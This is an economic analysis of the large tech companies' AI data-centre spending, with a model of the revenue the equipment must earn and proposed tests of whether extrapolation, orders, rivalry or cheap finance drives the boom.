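Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. In the third quarter of 2025 they spent about $114 billion, an annual rate of $457 billion. They have not given totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending will probably reach $1 trillion.

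Revenue is also growing quickly. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter (Gerut 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, rose 48 percent. Amazon expects its cloud business, AWS, to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Cloud revenue is an imperfect measure of AI revenue because it includes ordinary storage and computing and leaves out what AI earns in other businesses, for example by improving advertising.

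Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had $2.5 trillion of orders under contract but not yet delivered, up $160 billion in the quarter, according to 中财网's *北美云厂商Capex激增拖累现金流 但AI订单2.5万亿锁定长期增长* (2026), a Chinese summary of a broker's research. The broker argued that cash flow was weak because the companies had to pay for equipment before earning anything from it, and that cash flow would recover as more capacity came into use in 2027 and 2028.

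For now, the spending is using up most of the companies' cash. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026) reported that Alphabet's long-term debt had risen by about 479 percent in a year.

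The companies have therefore turned to investors for money. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) lists three deals from one week in October. Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds. Investors' beliefs matter more when companies pay for data centers this way than when they pay out of profits.

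### Optimistic companies and cautious forecasters

Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, tested whether companies that are optimistic about AI invest more. They searched transcripts of US companies' quarterly calls with investors for sentences about AI. They scored each call by subtracting the number of negative words in those sentences from the number of positive ones and dividing by the length of the call. They called a company "AI-positive" if its score was at least one standard deviation above the average since 2012. The share of AI-positive companies rose from almost none in 2016 to nearly 25 percent in late 2025.

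In the first three quarters of 2025, capital spending grew about 25 percentage points faster at AI-positive companies than at others. All of the growth in capital spending by listed companies since early 2024 came from the AI-positive group, while spending by the rest fell slightly.

The largest 1 percent of companies contributed 10 of the 11 percentage points that AI-positive companies added to investment growth in 2025, and most of that came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Many smaller companies were enthusiastic about AI without investing much more. Kalyani and Li suggest that these smaller companies rent computing from the largest ones, which gives the largest ones a reason to build.

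Spending could also cause optimism. An executive who has just committed $100 billion to data centers has to defend the decision to investors, so will naturally speak well of AI. The word count does not show whether optimism caused the spending, spending caused the optimism, or both were a sensible response to orders. Upbeat language is not reassuring in itself. Emery cites a 2019 study by Jiang and others in which a more positive tone in companies' disclosures came before faster investment growth and disappointing earnings.

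People outside the companies have been more cautious. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how much capacity the world's hyperscale data centers would have by the end of 2030. The median expert expected 92 gigawatts, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86 and the public 83. The experts' forecast implies growth of about 17 percent a year, whereas the four companies' spending rose 84 percent in the year to September 2026. The forecast is near the middle of the International Energy Agency's range of 62 to 108 gigawatts, so the experts may have relied on that range instead of extending a trend.

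The panel's forecast looks low beside the spending that analysts now expect, although capacity and spending need not grow at the same rate, because companies also replace old chips and pay more for better ones. Ma reports a projection that the four companies and Oracle will spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030, or about $4.8 trillion. If all of it went towards the 56 gigawatts that the panel expected the world to add between 2024 and 2030, each gigawatt would cost about $86 billion. Either much of the money will go towards replacements and other assets, or capacity will grow faster than the panel expected, or the companies will spend less than analysts project.

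The panel answered before the companies published their 2026 plans, so some members may have since raised their forecasts. In their written reasons, some members attributed the construction to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to greatly increase companies' revenue.

### How much revenue the equipment must earn

Suppose a company buys $100 billion of AI equipment that lasts five years and will be worth nothing after that. It requires a return of 10 percent a year. Half of the revenue from the equipment goes on electricity, staff and other running costs, which leaves a cash margin of 50 percent. The yearly revenue it needs is:

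revenue = (cost ÷ margin) × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the required return and n is the life of the equipment in years. At a 10 percent return over five years, the company needs $26.4 billion of cash a year, which requires $52.8 billion of annual revenue.

| Life of equipment | Cash needed per year | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | $23.0 billion | $45.9 billion |
| Five years | $26.4 billion | $52.8 billion |
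| Three years | $40.2 billion | $80.4 billion |

If the equipment lasts only three years, the company needs 52 percent more revenue each year. Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. Chips may keep working that long, but customers may not keep paying the same price once much better ones are available. If the equipment works for five years but the revenue from it falls by 20 percent a year, the company needs $75.3 billion in the first year, nearly as much as with a three-year life.

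In the same example, a moderate forecasting error can eliminate the return. If the company expects revenue of $52.8 billion a year for five years but gets $40 billion, or 24 percent less, it receives $20 billion in cash each year. After five years it has recovered its $100 billion and earned nothing on it. A company that expected demand to double in two years would have a similar shortfall if demand grew by 50 percent instead.

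Alphabet's figures allow a rough comparison with real revenue. In the third quarter, about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking, and the rest on data centers. If its full 2026 budget of about $200 billion is split the same way, it will spend $130 billion on equipment and $70 billion on buildings. With the assumptions above and a 20-year life for the buildings, the equipment and buildings together would need to bring in about $85 billion of revenue a year. If the equipment lasted three years, they would need to bring in $121 billion a year.

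Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose by about $15.6 billion over the past year, or $62 billion at an annual rate. That annual increase would have to be a little over a third larger for cloud sales alone to justify the 2026 budget, or roughly twice as large if the equipment lasted three years. This doesn't look impossible for a business whose revenue has just doubled. Alphabet also uses the equipment for search, advertising and its Gemini app, so the cloud business doesn't have to cover the whole cost. But the 50 percent margin is an assumption, and Alphabet will need still more revenue to pay for its larger 2027 budget.

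### Four explanations for the spending

Sales of AI computing have grown very fast, and managers may be extrapolating that demand, building for several more years like the last one. Wachter and Wachter estimate what companies must believe about AI, but their estimate can't show whether managers are right, because the method works equally well when the beliefs are mistaken.

Another explanation for the spending is that companies are simply filling orders. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Microsoft lowered its 2026 budget by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, which suggests that late supply, more than any loss of confidence, held back its spending.

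Orders and shortages are good evidence of demand today but less reliable evidence of demand over the next five years. When capacity is scarce, customers may reserve more than they need, or ask several suppliers for the same capacity. Some customers are AI developers that pay partly with investors' money. If those investors have extrapolated too far, the orders that cloud companies sign with these developers will reflect that optimism. Each cloud company also sees the same shortage, so together they could overbuild as the shipowners did.

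A third explanation is that companies fear falling behind. *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) describes computing capacity as the main source of competitive advantage in AI and says companies feel unable to slow down. A company may then accept a poor return on a data center because losing its customers would be worse, which is the prisoner's dilemma that Edward Chancellor described.

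Finally, high share prices may have made it cheaper for companies to raise money. To raise $95 billion at a share price of $1,000, a company has to issue 95 million new shares. If the price falls by 13 percent, it has to issue about 109 million, so existing owners give up more of the company to fund the same data centers. High share prices also make lenders more confident of being repaid. If extrapolation by investors has raised share prices, cheap funding could lead companies to overspend even when their managers are skeptical.

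The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if share prices fell while orders held up.

| Explanation | What companies would do | What would change their plans |
|---|---|---|
| Managers extrapolate demand | Keep spending as long as revenue grows | A slowdown in revenue growth |
| Signed orders and shortages | Keep spending | Cancellations or unused capacity |
| Fear of falling behind rivals | Keep spending as long as rivals do | A large rival cutting back |
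| Cheap finance | Cut spending, especially if they rely on outside money | Costlier debt and lower share prices |

Managers might also extrapolate from their own share price, taking a rise as a sign that their strategy is working. If so, they too should cut spending when shares fall, which would make the first and last explanations harder to tell apart.

### When share prices fell and spending plans did not

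Company results published at the end of October 2026 provided a partial test. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 percent, its largest one-day fall ever, and Amazon's fell by about 7 percent in late trading. Neither company lowered its spending plan for 2026, and both still expected to spend more in 2027. Meta raised the bottom of its spending range by $5 billion.

This counts somewhat against cheap finance as the main reason for the largest companies' spending. It does not help distinguish between the other three explanations, which all predict that companies would keep spending. It is also weak evidence of what the companies will do later, because they had already committed to much of the spending. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, along with $152 billion of leases that had not begun and other obligations. A company in that position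 cannot cut its budget quickly, whatever its managers now think.

Finance seems to matter more for weaker companies. Ma reports that borrowing costs had soared for "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI computing, and that these companies might have to cut spending. If they cut it while customers are still waiting, that would be evidence that cheap credit had supported at least part of the boom.

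Higher spending alone did not make share prices fall. Microsoft's shares rose by about 4 percent after it reported strong results, although it too expected its spending to accelerate. Alphabet and Amazon, by contrast, had missed analysts' forecasts for revenue and earnings, and growth in Google's search revenue had slowed from 17 to 12 percent in one quarter. Investors may have been worried about both the data centers and the older businesses that help pay for them.

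At the start of November, Subhani still expected spending to remain high because demand exceeded supply. The companies had set out these plans before the further sell-off later that month. Their next results, due early in 2027, will be more informative because they should include budgets for a year in which fewer purchases are already fixed. Budget cuts by companies with full order books would point to finance as the reason. If one company cut its budget and the others quickly followed, fear of rivals would be a more likely reason.

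### Separating the explanations

Researchers could test the explanations more systematically by estimating how each company's spending responds to several influences at once:

growth in spending = a + b × (past share return) + c × (past revenue growth) + d × (growth in orders) + e × (use of capacity)

If companies are only meeting demand, d and e should be positive and b and c close to zero. A positive c would mean that companies spend more after fast growth even when their orders and capacity use don't justify it. A positive b would suggest that share prices affect spending, either by affecting companies' access to finance or by influencing managers' beliefs. If finance is the reason, the effect should be larger at companies that depend on outside money. Adding rivals' recent spending would help to detect fear of falling behind.

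None of these results would show that managers had made a mistake. Past growth may be a good guide to future demand, and a rising share price may reflect real news that has not yet reached the order book. The second step is therefore to check what the companies earned:

actual profit − forecast profit = f + g × (spending growth explained by past returns and past revenue growth)

The forecast should be the one managers held when they approved the spending. If g is negative, profits predictably fell further short of the forecast when past gains had pushed up spending. That would match the pattern Gennaioli and colleagues found among finance chiefs. If g is zero, companies may have made or lost money, but following the trend did not cause predictable errors. Kothari and colleagues came close to this test for US companies as a whole, but they did not control for orders or capacity use.

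Orders are the hardest part to measure. If customers have extrapolated too far, controlling for their orders will hide the error researchers are looking for, much as counting IT investment as a fundamental can hide a bubble in share prices. Researchers could count only orders that customers could pay for out of existing revenue, and see whether the results change.

There is also very little data. Four companies over the 15 quarters from the start of 2023 to September 2026 provide 60 observations, all from one boom and mostly reflecting the same news. Adding chipmakers, power suppliers and neoclouds would help, but they are part of the same boom. If equipment bought in 2026 lasts five years, nobody will know its full return until about 2031.

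Amazon's growth forecast allows an earlier check. If AWS grows by 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, its yearly revenue will almost double. A shortfall at one company could be bad luck, but extrapolation would be the more likely cause if forecasts fell short across the industry, and fell short most at the companies that had been growing fastest when they placed their orders.
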